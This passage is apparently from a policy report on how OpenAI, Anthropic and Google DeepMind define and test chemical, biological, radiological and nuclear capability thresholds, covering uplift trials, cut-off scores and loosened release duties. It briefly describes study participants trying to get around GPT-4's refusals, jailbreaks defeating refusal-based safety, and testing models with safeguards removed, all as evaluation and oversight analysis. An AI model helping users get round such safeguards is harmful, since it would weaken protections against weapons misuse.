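Whole-chain wording can also miss a danger spread across several models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two of the five stages are bottlenecks with a 5 percent chance of success, and the other three have an 80 percent chance. If failures are independent, about 1 group in 1,000 completes the chain. One company's model raises the chance at one bottleneck to 50 percent, and another company's model does the same at the other. With either model alone, about 13 groups in 1,000 succeed, which a developer might consider too few to matter. With both, about 128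 succeed. Each company could judge its own model to be below a whole-chain threshold, even though both models would cross a threshold for single steps.

Removing one obstacle achieves little if a harder one remains, and research on past weapons programs suggests that the hardest obstacles are often practical. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) examined the Soviet and American programs and several smaller ones. She argued that success depended heavily on tacit knowledge (skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down) and on managers who could keep skilled people working together, so access to information and materials was not enough.

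The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman, Terrance Leighton and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and describe the cult's biological program as a failure. The cult released biological material several times in the early 1990s without any known deaths, although its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. More help with release would not have made the biological attacks succeed if the cult had no effective agent to release.

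These histories are evidence against Google DeepMind's 2024 justification for its amateur level, which treated information as the main bottleneck. If novices mainly lack practiced skill, instructions may raise their scores at several stages and still leave them unable to do the work.

The argument is weaker against a model than against a manual, because a model can respond when something goes wrong. OpenAI includes "skill-building" and "assistance with laboratory work" in its definition of the biological and chemical category, so it evidently expects models to provide some practical help. The evidence is less clear on how much help they provide than on what they know. In April 2026 the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with biological content filtering turned off. They outscored every expert on tests of specialist knowledge. They also did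 well on tests that required them to carry out tasks, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive. Even a perfect score on either kind of test would not show how much practical skill a novice could gain from the model.

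## Checking which weapons a threshold covers

The weapons a threshold covers also affect how easily a model can reach it. Of the three developers, only OpenAI dropped nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025. It did so in April, two months after Google DeepMind added them, while Anthropic kept them until February 2026.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CBRN | CBRN | Biological and chemical, from April | Unchanged |
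| Anthropic | Any means of catastrophic misuse | CBRN, from October | CBRN | Chemical and biological, from February |
| Google DeepMind | No framework | Biological, from May | CBRN, from February | CBRN |

Google DeepMind added three classes of weapon to its list. It was already testing for the relevant capabilities in 2024, and the change attached safeguards to them. But it also required a "mass casualty event", which a radiological device would seldom cause, so the change extended the framework's coverage less than the new name suggests.

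### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a "research category", its term for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five of its criteria for close tracking. It promises to study how such harm could occur, develop ways to measure the capability and publish summaries where feasible. The category has no High or Critical level. If a model acquired the capability, OpenAI's "potential response" is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. The framework does not require OpenAI to hold back a release or halt development on these grounds.

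OpenAI's reasons mostly concern nuclear weapons. Basic design information is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder also needs fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It does not say which of its five criteria nuclear risk fails, but this argument suggests it fails the one that requires a risk to be measurable.

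OpenAI says it made nuclear risks a research priority because it expects them to be "of substantially greater severity," so low severity was not a reason for the move.

The case for moving radiological weapons is weaker. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it doesn't require fissile material or a secret design. OpenAI writes only that its nuclear work informs its work on radiological risks, which it calls "related but distinct". It could have argued that a dirty bomb would rarely kill thousands of people, but it did not.

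OpenAI also narrowed the automation test for its Critical level to cover only biological threats, an edit its change log does not mention. A model that could make a known nerve agent without human help would now probably be rated High, because it could surely help a novice make one too. OpenAI would then have to put safeguards in place before release, whereas under the 2023 version it would have stopped further development.

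OpenAI's companion document for Californian and European law again calls the category CBRN, but the category's two upper tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. The document repeats the 2025 reasoning about nuclear weapons almost word for word.

### Biological tests in place of chemical ones

OpenAI's thresholds still cover chemical weapons, but a footnote changes how the company judges them. OpenAI will build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. It will prioritize biological tests, and use their results as indicators of High and Critical for the whole category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

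That is a good reason to spend more effort on testing biology, but it doesn't show that biological scores predict a model's skill with chemical weapons. They may to some extent, since both kinds of work involve reading technical papers, planning experiments and working out why one failed. But the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with sarin even though its biological program failed. Anyone who had judged its chemical ability by its biological results would have underestimated it.

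The substitution can go wrong in two ways. If a model is strong in biology and weak in chemistry, OpenAI will protect against chemical misuse that the model could hardly assist. The more serious error is that OpenAI may miss a real danger when a model is strong in chemistry but weak in biology. This second error matters only while the model's biological results are below High, because a High verdict covers the whole category. It could matter again at Critical, where OpenAI also relies on biological tests.

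### What Anthropic tested under the name CBRN

Anthropic's thresholds covered all four classes of weapon throughout 2025, but its published results covered only biological weapons. The Claude Opus 4 system card lists nine CBRN evaluations in two tables, and all nine concern biology. Anthropic wrote that it focused mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and relied on partners to assess the rest. It ran no chemical tests of its own and used analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. To explain why it could not rule out CBRN-3, it cited the model's biological knowledge and its performance on biosecurity tasks.

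Later cards followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists only biological results under "CBRN evaluations". The card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten evaluations, all biological. In its short passage on chemical risks, Anthropic no longer mentions the two government institutes and reports only that it monitors for such risks.

For nuclear and radiological weapons, Anthropic relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The partnership began in early 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), government experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the NNSA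 gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so neither outsiders nor Anthropic could examine the detailed evidence for two of the four classes of weapon.

The partnership also produced a safeguard described in Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the NNSA supplied and could share outside government. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 21, when the classifier was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

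In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons query, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were weapons queries (0.038 ÷ 0.052). Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and mostly innocent, so false alarms are a bigger problem in actual use. There, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second tool cleared after reviewing flagged conversations together. A verdict depends on how much the model could help users, and even a perfect classifier would show only what they ask about.

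The future of the nuclear work became uncertain in early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

The order cannot explain why Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds, because version 3.0 had taken effect days earlier. Anthropic's change log calls that version a "comprehensive rewrite" but gives no reason for the narrower list. Part of the wider scope remains in a threshold for automated research, which lists weapons development among the fields where fast progress could threaten international security. A model would reach that threshold if it could automate or dramatically speed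 up the work of large, top-tier research teams, but for now Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research.

### How the list changes a verdict

A model reaches a threshold that covers several classes of weapon if it gives enough help with any one of them. The longer the list, the harder it is to show that a model is below the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is 95 percent sure that a model is below the threshold for each of four classes, and that its doubts about each are independent. It can be only about 81 percent sure that the model is below the threshold for all four, because 0.95^4 is about 0.81. With two classes, the figure is just over 90 percent. A developer that required 90 percent confidence would change its verdict on this model by cutting the list from four classes to two.

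The next table shows how the real changes affect four invented cases in which the model helps a great deal. The OpenAI column refers to the High threshold, and the Anthropic column refers to either of the company's CBRN thresholds and their 2026 replacements.

| What the model enables | OpenAI, 2023 → 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 → 2026 | Google DeepMind, 2024 → late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates on a modest budget make and release a known agent that could kill thousands | Yes → Yes | Yes → Yes | Yes → Yes |
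| Chemistry graduates make and use a known chemical weapon that could kill a dozen people | Yes → Yes | Yes → Probably not | No → No |
| Physics graduates build and use a radiological device that kills few people but closes a city center | Yes → No | Yes → No | No → Only if the harm counts as severe |
| A moderately resourced state with its own nuclear experts builds a nuclear weapon much sooner | No → No | Yes → No | No → Only if the state counts as "medium resourced" |

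The last row shows that Anthropic gave up its CBRN-4 threshold, the only one of the three developers' thresholds that clearly covered help to a state's nuclear program.

A longer list also means that evidence about one class of weapon can trigger safeguards against the others. Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude 4 You*, describes deployment measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic adopted safeguards for all four because of biological evidence. If a threshold listed only two classes and left out nuclear weapons, the same evidence would not require a developer to guard against nuclear misuse, although the developer could still choose to. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building nuclear weapons and tests whether they do.

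### Narrowing by severity

A developer can also exclude weapons by requiring a minimum level of harm. Since February 2026, Anthropic's lower threshold has covered only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the policy gives no figure for such damages. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe dangers, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

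A nerve agent spread efficiently through a crowd might meet Anthropic's 2023 standard of thousands of deaths. Hardly any chemical weapon would meet the 2026 description, and perhaps only the most contagious of the known biological agents would. The footnote defines "catastrophic risk" but not "catastrophic damages", so it does not establish which standard applies. The word "potential" makes the threshold somewhat easier to reach, because a weapon only has to be capable of such damage, even if a particular attack does not cause it.

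The higher threshold, for novel weapons, excludes even more. COVID-19 did so much damage because it spread from person to person, which no chemical does. A chemical weapon would have to reach its victims directly, in quantities that few groups could make or disperse. Anthropic names chemical weapons in both the February and May versions of this threshold, but in both, the comparison with COVID-19 leaves little besides pandemic agents. The wording did move closer to Anthropic's testing, which had focused on pandemics since at least 2025.

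OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm at different levels in two documents. The Preparedness Framework uses thousands of deaths or grave injuries as a standard for choosing which categories to track. The companion document counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would therefore be severe harm only in the companion document. Neither figure is part of the definition of High, so the difference should not affect a verdict.

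### Whether the narrowing was justified

The best argument for a shorter list is that a developer should not promise more in a threshold than it can check. Someone who read only Anthropic's 2025 policy could easily have believed that the company tested its models on all four classes of weapon. Physical barriers also matter. A terrorist group with perfect instructions for a nuclear weapon would still lack fissile material, so a model's advice would add little to the danger. Materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons, because an agent can multiply from a small sample.

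That argument is much weaker for states. A government with reactors and enrichment plants may already have the material but lack the knowledge that a model could supply. Secrecy is not a decisive reason to exclude nuclear weapons either, because the NNSA did test Claude. Anthropic or OpenAI could keep nuclear weapons in its framework, let the government do the testing and publish only whether a model had reached the threshold. Outsiders would have to trust a verdict they could not examine, and the arrangement would last only as long as the developer and the government cooperated. It would still commit the developer to act on a bad result.

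Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's criteria limit the framework to dangers someone can already measure. This objection is stronger for nuclear risks than for biological ones. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be exceptionally severe, but it appears to have left them out of its thresholds because it could not measure them.

Unlike nuclear weapons, chemical weapons require no fissile material, and government institutes were already analyzing chemical risks from AI models in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could have run more chemical tests, but both said they had put biology first.

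## Turning threshold wording into tests that can rule it out

After a developer decides which people, stages and weapons a threshold covers, it still has to find out whether a particular model reaches it. No test directly measures whether a model can "significantly help a novice", so the developer has to infer the answer from scores on substitute tasks. The frameworks leave most of that inference unspecified.

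### From a sentence to a verdict

In its policy of March 2025, Anthropic described every step of this work except the choice of a cut-off score. With that step added, the sequence is:

1. Pick a threat model, meaning a specific account of who attacks, by what route, where they would get stuck and what harm would follow. Anthropic must argue that it has found the likeliest and most serious ones, and that no untested one carries substantial risk.
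2. Choose proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous work. Anthropic must also check that a poor score reflects the model's limits and not a badly designed test.
3. Set a cut-off, the score at which the developer will start to worry or stop worrying.
4. Remove refusals, because a model that declines to answer scores badly whatever it knows. Anthropic assumes that attackers may get past the safeguards or steal the weights, so it tests versions without safety training and gives them the tools a realistic attacker would have.
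5. Add a margin for later improvement, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after the tests end.
6. Decide. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy rule on a written report. An unconvincing case counts as reaching the threshold.

Anthropic publishes its cut-offs in system cards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* welcomed the numbers but could not see why the policy left them out. The complaint is fair, because Anthropic can change a number in a system card without revising the policy or adding an entry to its change log.

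In the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed it. Most are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are much harder to run and usually need human volunteers. A rule-out test is like the written part of a driving exam. Someone who fails it is probably not ready to drive, but passing does not prove that they are.

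### Planning with and without the model

The Anthropic test that most closely matches the company's threshold wording is a trial in which people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group has basic internet resources, and another also has Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte grade the plans against a detailed rubric.

Anthropic ran the trial twice for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with outside participants and once with its own employees. Both groups had 12 hours over two days. Anthropic did not report the group sizes. For the Claude 4 models, it used groups of 8 to 10 outside participants, who had up to two days.

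| Participants | Model | Average score without it | Average score with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | About 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | About 2.1 |
| Outside | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Outside | Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It attributes both figures to its threat analysis, which it has not published. Opus 4's ratio was therefore in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out CBRN-3.

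That caution was justified, because the groups were too small to estimate the ratio precisely. Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures mean. If ± 13 is the standard deviation (the spread of individual participants' scores), the average of each nine-person group is uncertain by about 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points. The relative uncertainty of the ratio is then √((4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²), or about 0.19, and the 95 percent range for Opus 4 is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If ± 13 is instead a 95 percent margin around the average, the range is wider, about 1.4 to 4.4, and both ranges include 2.8.

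The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.5 on the first assumption and 0.9 to 3.0 on the second. Anthropic placed Sonnet 4 below the threshold, but the trial alone supports that verdict only if the ± figures are standard deviations. To rule out a threshold, a developer needs the top of the plausible range, not just the best estimate, to be below the cut-off.

### A cut-off that no model could reach

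No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 in this trial, however dangerous it was. If people without the model average 25 percent, even a group with perfect scores would reach a ratio of only 100 ÷ 25, or 4.

Anthropic derived the figure of 5 for a "real-world" trial, in which very few people might succeed unaided. If 1 person in 100 succeeds without a model and 5 in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 5, and it could go as high as 100. A ratio of average marks has a lower maximum, because partial credit raises the control group's score.

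The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card has a more usable mark. Before the trial, Anthropic registered an average of 80 percent in the assisted group as a sign that a model had reached the threshold, and said that averages under 50 percent would suggest several key steps were wrong. An average of 80 percent against a control score of 25 percent is a ratio of 3.2, which a model could achieve. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic lists "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5 but does not define it. If it means the assisted group's score, it is the same as the earlier mark. If it means the difference between the groups, no model could reach it either, because the control group's average left room for a gain of only 75 points.

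None of this affected Opus 4, whose 63 percent falls between 50 and 80. But it means the published ratios could clear a model or leave it in doubt, and could not have shown that it was dangerous.

The ratio of 2.53 also compares the quality of plans that would all have failed, because every participant in the Claude 4 trial, with or without the model, made at least one critical error. A plan that scores 63 percent might be one correction away from working, or it might contain an error that the participant could never find.

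Anthropic regards written trials as much weaker proxies than real-world trials, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It still applied similar cut-offs to both and considered this conservative. That is reasonable for skill and materials, which are obstacles to a real attack, but persistence helps the attacker. The 2025 policy assumes an attacker has up to a year, and people who fail to produce a sound plan in two days might manage it in a year with the same model.

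Even so, Anthropic was doing more of this work than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, compared seven developers in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It credited Anthropic with one such trial and the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with none. The count leaves out a study of GPT-4 that OpenAI published in January 2024.

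### The tests around the trial

The following table lists tests from the two system cards that Anthropic relies on in addition to the planning trial. In most of them, the model answers questions or carries out tasks without a human participant.

| What the test scores | Cut-off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, multi-step tasks that the model does alone | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% on one task | 83% and 72% on two tasks |
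| Sensitive knowledge questions answered at least as well as experts | More than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions that include images | Expert level, defined differently in each card | Above experts | Above experts |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four parts | Anthropic called the test saturated | Human level or better on three |
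| Unusual problems in harmless biological engineering | None; a score like 3.7 Sonnet's is weak evidence of safety | 41% | 45% |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. It passed the mark for ruling the threshold in on one long task, but on the knowledge questions it did no better than its predecessor and fell ten short of the cut-off. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process and critical errors in others. They had no fixed cut-off and gave a written judgment.

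Sonnet 4 is a better test of how firmly Anthropic applies its numbers. It scored 55 percent and 63.5 percent on the long tasks, and only scores below 50 percent rule the threshold out. Anthropic's rules call for more evaluation when a score is between 50 and 80 percent, and it cleared Sonnet 4 based on the other results. This was within the rules, but it shows that developers who publish a cut-off still have to judge how to combine tests. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers to base a verdict on several kinds of evidence, because one test is unlikely to settle the matter, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

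Anthropic keeps some cut-offs and results secret because they are sensitive, so the public cannot repeat the whole calculation. It does give the full assessment to the outside partners who test its models before release.

### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI sets indicative thresholds only for automated tests. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to set these thresholds in advance and run the tests on every model the framework covers. It can then order a "deep dive", which might include questioning by experts, a laboratory study or tests by an outside organization.

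If no automated result crosses its indicative threshold, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. The thresholds therefore help determine which models get the slower, more realistic tests. If OpenAI sets them too high, it may never collect the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.

The framework gives no figures for these thresholds. OpenAI's promise to publish its capability evaluations does not mention them either, and the company may redact or summarize what it publishes. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also commits OpenAI to publishing its findings with each frontier model. OpenAI could keep both promises and still publish a score without the threshold it was judged against, so readers could not tell how close the model came to reaching it.

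OpenAI's mock scorecard from 2023 shows how such a mark might have looked. In one line, results were equal with and without GPT ("X% vs X%"), and in another, fewer than "X%" more participants succeeded at a task with GPT's help. The CBRN examples describe a model at the Low level, so even with the numbers filled in, they would not have shown what result would make a model High.

### Leaving room for improvement

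The three developers allow for improvements after testing in different ways.

Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a model to be unlikely to reach a threshold even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, unless those improvements are surprisingly large. Anthropic also forecasts how much test results will rise before the next full assessment. That assessment is due when a model's "effective compute", which combines computing power and better algorithms, has grown fourfold on relevant tests, or when six months of smaller improvements have accumulated. Anthropic concedes that these effects are very hard to estimate, and its policy does not specify how many points of margin to allow for them on any test.

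Google DeepMind ties its margin to its testing schedule. Under version 3.0 of its framework, an alert threshold should warn the company if a model may reach a critical capability level before the next risk assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 80 would mean a model had reached the critical level, that scores rise 3 points a month and that assessments are six months apart. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 62 (80 − 18). If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the company must either lower the threshold to 44 or test every three months. The framework provides for both responses when the "safety buffer" becomes too small, but gives no figures for the buffer or for any alert threshold.

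This is a sensible reason to move a cut-off without rewording the critical level. It also means that a model could trigger an alert that an equally capable model avoided a year earlier.

OpenAI's framework has no comparable margin. Instead, OpenAI watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed. This approach depends on OpenAI noticing an improvement soon after attackers can use it.

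### The GPT-4 study

OpenAI's study of GPT-4 included people much like those described in its 2023 High threshold, which gave the example of someone with one introductory biology course. It recruited 50 students with at least one university biology course and 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest would be disqualified for using any generative AI.

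Graders scored the written answers for accuracy on a 10-point scale, without knowing which ones GPT-4 had helped with. With GPT-4, the experts' average rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. The correction is standard, because someone who makes dozens of comparisons will find a few apparent effects by chance. But OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been its only comparison, since it would not have needed the correction. The same answers could therefore support "no significant uplift" or "significant uplift", depending on how many comparisons the researchers chose to make.

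OpenAI did not treat the result as proof of safety. It pointed out that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects, and that ordinary statistical tests are designed to prevent false alarms. When testing for a dangerous capability, missing a real effect may do far more harm than a false alarm.

The students' small gain is particularly hard to interpret. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, but the students had the ordinary version, which sometimes refused, and they spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. About 10 percent of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts'. So the study did not remove refusals for the group that mattered most to the High threshold, and the students' gain of 0.25 may understate what a model without safeguards could have done for them. The students were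 also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, so their results are a less reliable guide to how people with one introductory course would perform.

To judge whether the gains mattered, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. It did not report when it chose that cut-off. It found much the same pattern with a cut-off of 7, but too few people scored 9 or 10 to support a conclusion at those levels. The similar result at 7 makes it less likely that the finding depended on a convenient cut-off. However, setting any cut-off requires knowing how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know this.

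### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work in a real laboratory, which the written studies had left out. In their randomized trial of 153 novices, those who had help from mid-2025 AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a core set of biology tasks than those who did not.

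This trial matches the thresholds' wording more closely than any other described here, because its participants were novices and had to do the work themselves. It is good evidence that the models of that period did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It also gives a reason to doubt that a ratio measured on paper, such as Opus 4's 2.53, would hold in the laboratory, although the two trials used different people and tasks.

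A finding of "no significant difference" is still weaker than one that rules out a dangerous amount of help. Suppose, with invented results, that 4 of 76 people complete the tasks without a model and 11 of 77 complete them with one. The completion rate with the model is about 2.7 times the rate without it, which is just inside the range that Anthropic calls acceptable, and the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But the 95 percent range for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 8, so the data would be compatible with both no help and a dangerous amount.

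A trial of this size can rule out larger effects. If the model had multiplied the success rate by five, about 20 of the 77 would have finished, and the difference would have been obvious. A null result would therefore be strong evidence against a fivefold uplift but much weaker evidence against a 2.8-fold one. If only 1 person in 100 succeeded without a model, the trial could easily miss even a fivefold uplift. This is a serious limitation, because the tasks that matter most for a threshold are the ones novices hardly ever complete.

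Another limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026.

### What a reassuring result can rule out

Each design leaves different possibilities open, even when the result is reassuring.

| Design | What a low result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the model | That the model has the knowledge the questions cover | That it could help with something the questions missed |
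| Long tasks for the model alone | That the model can do this work without a person | That a person could succeed by correcting its mistakes |
| Written plans by people with and without the model | A large improvement in planning within the time allowed | That people with more time, or a second chance, would do better |
| Practical laboratory work by novices | A large improvement on the tasks tested, if enough people took part | Smaller improvements, other tasks and newer models |

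The second row shows why OpenAI used human participants for GPT-4. People adapt their questions, notice errors and ask again, so a model may be more useful to them than its unaided score suggests. It may also be less useful, if it can answer a question that a novice doesn't know to ask.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends trials with people to test whether a model can help non-experts solve problems as they arise. It recommends question sets and laboratory-style tasks to measure what a model knows and can do alone. The thresholds for novices concern help to people, so a developer that runs only automated tests has to argue for the link between the model's score and the novice's success. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined how well such tests track the real danger, starting from Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Anthropic wrote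 that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model.

### How cut-offs move while the wording stands still

Anthropic kept the wording of its lower threshold the same between the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 system cards, but several of the measurements used to assess it changed.

The most important change was to the rubric for the planning trial. Under Deloitte's updated, stricter rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, while the cut-offs stayed at 2.8 and 5, so the threshold became harder to reach. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5 instead of 2.53, well outside the acceptable range. The proportion might not have held, and Anthropic's verdict would have been the same either way. But comparing 2.1 with 2.53 would make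 Opus 4 look like a modest advance. Anthropic also published the older model's score under the new rubric, which allows a fair comparison and shows a rise from 1.53 to 2.53.

A test also cannot help rule out a threshold once every new model passes it. In the 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic declared LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling the threshold out. It still ran the test on Opus 4 and reported the same cut-off, though by then the test was useful mainly for tracking progress. For the virology questions with images, Anthropic lowered the cut-off from expert-level results in every subfield in the 3.7 Sonnet card to the average expert score of 22.1 percent in the Opus 4 card. The change made no practical difference because 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the new cut-off.

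Other tests lack a human comparison. Anthropic used problems in biological engineering to test for its higher threshold. SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would score about 10 percent on them, but nobody had yet measured it. Anthropic therefore compared Opus 4's score with 3.7 Sonnet's and took their similarity as weak evidence that little had changed. This has the same weakness as a moving baseline, because small gains can add up unnoticed. Anthropic recognized this danger and did not treat the test as a strong rule-out.

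Scores also depend on how a developer counts repeated attempts. Opus 4 averaged 45 percent on those problems, but scored 81 percent when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 was right. For the long tasks, it reported results based on five attempts. Either method may suit its test, but switching methods between models could make scores rise or fall sharply even if the models were equally capable.

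Choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores is the hardest failure for an outsider to detect. If a model scores 63 percent, its developer can find respectable reasons to set the cut-off at 60 or at 70. Anthropic's registered cut-off of 80 percent and OpenAI's promise to fix its indicative thresholds in advance are both meant to prevent this. These safeguards would be more convincing if the companies published the cut-offs before testing, because readers currently learn of a cut-off only with the result, if at all.

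As automated tests become less useful, verdicts depend more on slow work by people. In its outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's case on novel weapons relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human effort. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for that threshold in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8.

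## Judging whether a revision loosened or tightened what the developer must do

A threshold matters because of what the developer must do once a model reaches it, and a developer can change that duty without changing the threshold or its tests. Lighter duties may also affect verdicts, because a company has a strong reason to resist concluding that a model has crossed the threshold if it would then have to withdraw the model. It can more easily reach that conclusion as a precaution if it only has to keep its existing safeguards.

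To compare two versions of a duty, a reader needs to know what triggers it, what the developer must then do and by when, who decides whether that is enough, and what exceptions the developer allows itself. A duty is looser if it starts later, demands less or has more exceptions, and tighter if the reverse is true. But developers often replace a specific rule with a general goal. For example, a hypothetical developer might replace a promise to fix every known jailbreak within 48 hours with a promise to fix each one in time to prevent serious harm. The new promise is stricter if harm could come within a day, and looser if the developer thinks it has a month. The following tables mark such changes "unclear". Whether the duty became stricter or looser, outsiders can usually no longer tell if the developer has kept its promise.

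### OpenAI: from a score to a judgment

The first column shows the duties that OpenAI set itself in its 2023 beta, and the second shows what replaced them.

| Duty in December 2023 | Duty since April 2025 | Change | OpenAI's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model only if it scores Medium or lower with safeguards | Release a High model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Unclear | Rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model is a "flawed approach" | "Sufficiently" has no fixed meaning |
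| Develop a model further only if it scores High or lower with safeguards | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Unclear | Critical capabilities create new kinds of threat | OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt |
| Harden security by the time a model reaches High | Apply a published list of security practices to High models | Tighter | Stronger models need safeguards that OpenAI can rely on | The list draws heavily on ordinary industry practice |
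| Test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Test before each covered release, and earlier if forecasts suggest a severe risk | Looser | Frequent releases need faster tests | A dangerous model could exist inside the company before anyone tests it fully |
| Have independent outsiders audit tests and safeguards | Use outsiders if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available | Looser | None given | OpenAI chooses when anyone checks its work |
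| Hold emergency drills, ideally every year | None | Looser | Continuous red-teaming (simulated attacks) is "more durable" | Red-teaming tests the safeguards, while a drill tests the staff |

In a February 7 update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it could release only models that scored Medium or lower after safeguards. It dropped this Medium rule 67 days later, when it published its new framework.

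OpenAI had good reason to abandon the method, because rerunning the tests could overrate refusals and underrate monitoring. A model that refuses dangerous questions will do badly on a test made of them, but it may answer them all once someone finds a jailbreak. If OpenAI bans users after a few suspicious messages, an attacker gets much less help, but the model's test score stays the same.

The old rule did, however, limit how much danger could remain. Under the published definition of Medium, a released model might still help experts with known threats, but must not meaningfully help people with basic training to create them. The new standard, "sufficiently minimize", sets no such limit. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's capability, the harm it could cause, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that other companies' models already create. The chief executive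 or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks". The beta gave the same person the final say, so the revision changed the standard more than it changed who decides.

OpenAI must also document more. A Safeguards Report must list each way the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. For models beyond High, OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards. These requirements give readers more detail about the safeguards but don't set a standard for how well they must work.

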